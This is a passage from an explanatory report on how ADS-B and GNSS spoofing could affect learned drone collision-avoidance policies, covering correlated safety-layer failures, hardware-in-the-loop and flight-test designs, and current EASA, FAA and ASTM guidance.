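ADS-B broadcasts may become more important, because the NTSB wants the FAA to require aircraft to carry ADS-B receivers wherever they must already carry transmitters. More aircraft would then receive any false broadcast, but the receivers would also help crews find one another in ordinary traffic, and that benefit probably outweighs the added exposure.

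Spoofing can also make safety layers fail together. IATA's risk assessment lists false ADS-B positions and the loss of TCAS among the possible effects of interference, and both raise the risk of a mid-air collision. Suppose a backup layer fails in 1% of ordinary encounters but in 20% of those where interference has also misled the main system. Using the 1% figure for the encounters with interference would understate the final risk by a factor of 20.

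### What flight tests would add

None of the studies described so far tested a learned avoidance policy with falsified data on a real aircraft in flight. The TCAS demonstration used certified equipment and the Washington alerts occurred on real flights, but both involved TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. Claims about how a learned policy would behave in flight with false inputs are therefore predictions.

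Hardware-in-the-loop testing is an intermediate step between simulation and flight. Engineers connect the drone's real receiver, autopilot and computer to a simulator that supplies the motion and traffic. If they falsify the data before it reaches the receiver, they can measure how often the drone accepts it, how the navigation filter changes the error and how long each decision takes. They can also check whether the drone's response makes the false position easier to detect.

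A flight test adds wind, signal reflections from buildings and lost messages, and it can do so without putting two aircraft on a collision course. A real drone flies while its computer receives data about a simulated intruder, and engineers can alter the reported positions in software. Broadcasting false signals outdoors would be a more complete test but could affect other users. Longo and colleagues ran their experiment in a shielded enclosure because the law prohibits such transmissions.

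Flight tests can't measure rare collisions directly, because that would take far too many flights, but they can check the simulator. Engineers could replay each test flight in simulation and compare the policy's commands, the delays and the true distance from the simulated intruder. If the results matched across many kinds of false data, the simulator's estimates of rare outcomes would be more credible. If the real drone consistently reacted two seconds later than the simulated one, engineers would know that the published NMAC counts were too low.

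### What regulators ask for

Regulators' advice on false navigation data is mostly about crewed aircraft. In its July 2026 bulletin, EASA recommends that airlines train crews to recognise spoofing, keep other means of navigation available and report every spoofing event. Airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, because the volume of reports had become a burden. EASA also asks manufacturers to assess the combined effects of jamming and spoofing on their products and to tell operators how to respond. The recommendations do not distinguish between learned and rule-based systems or set a minimum performance standard for either.

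When EASA and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, published a joint plan on GNSS interference in March 2026, EASA's director Florian Guillermet said that short-term measures such as raising pilots' awareness had contained the threat so far. But "it is clear that more needs to be done" (Papageorgiou, 2026, *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference*). Pilot awareness wouldn't help a drone that flies itself. Careen recommends keeping ground-based navigation aids as a backup, but small drones generally don't carry receivers for them.

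GAO reports that the FAA imposes cybersecurity requirements on new aircraft technology when it certifies the equipment or approves its operation. A developer of a learned policy could therefore have to address false data even without a rule specific to AI. The developer would still need an agreed level of threat to design for, which remains undecided while the FAA's risk assessments are unfinished. EASA's first proposed AI rules postpone reinforcement learning to a later stage.

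A regulator could adapt the existing ASTM limit of 0.30 on a drone's NMAC risk ratio by running a similar test with falsified data. Whether the hypothetical policy in the earlier table passed would depend on the mix of encounters, so a usable rule would have to specify the traffic, the size and duration of the false offset, and the number of aircraft affected at once.
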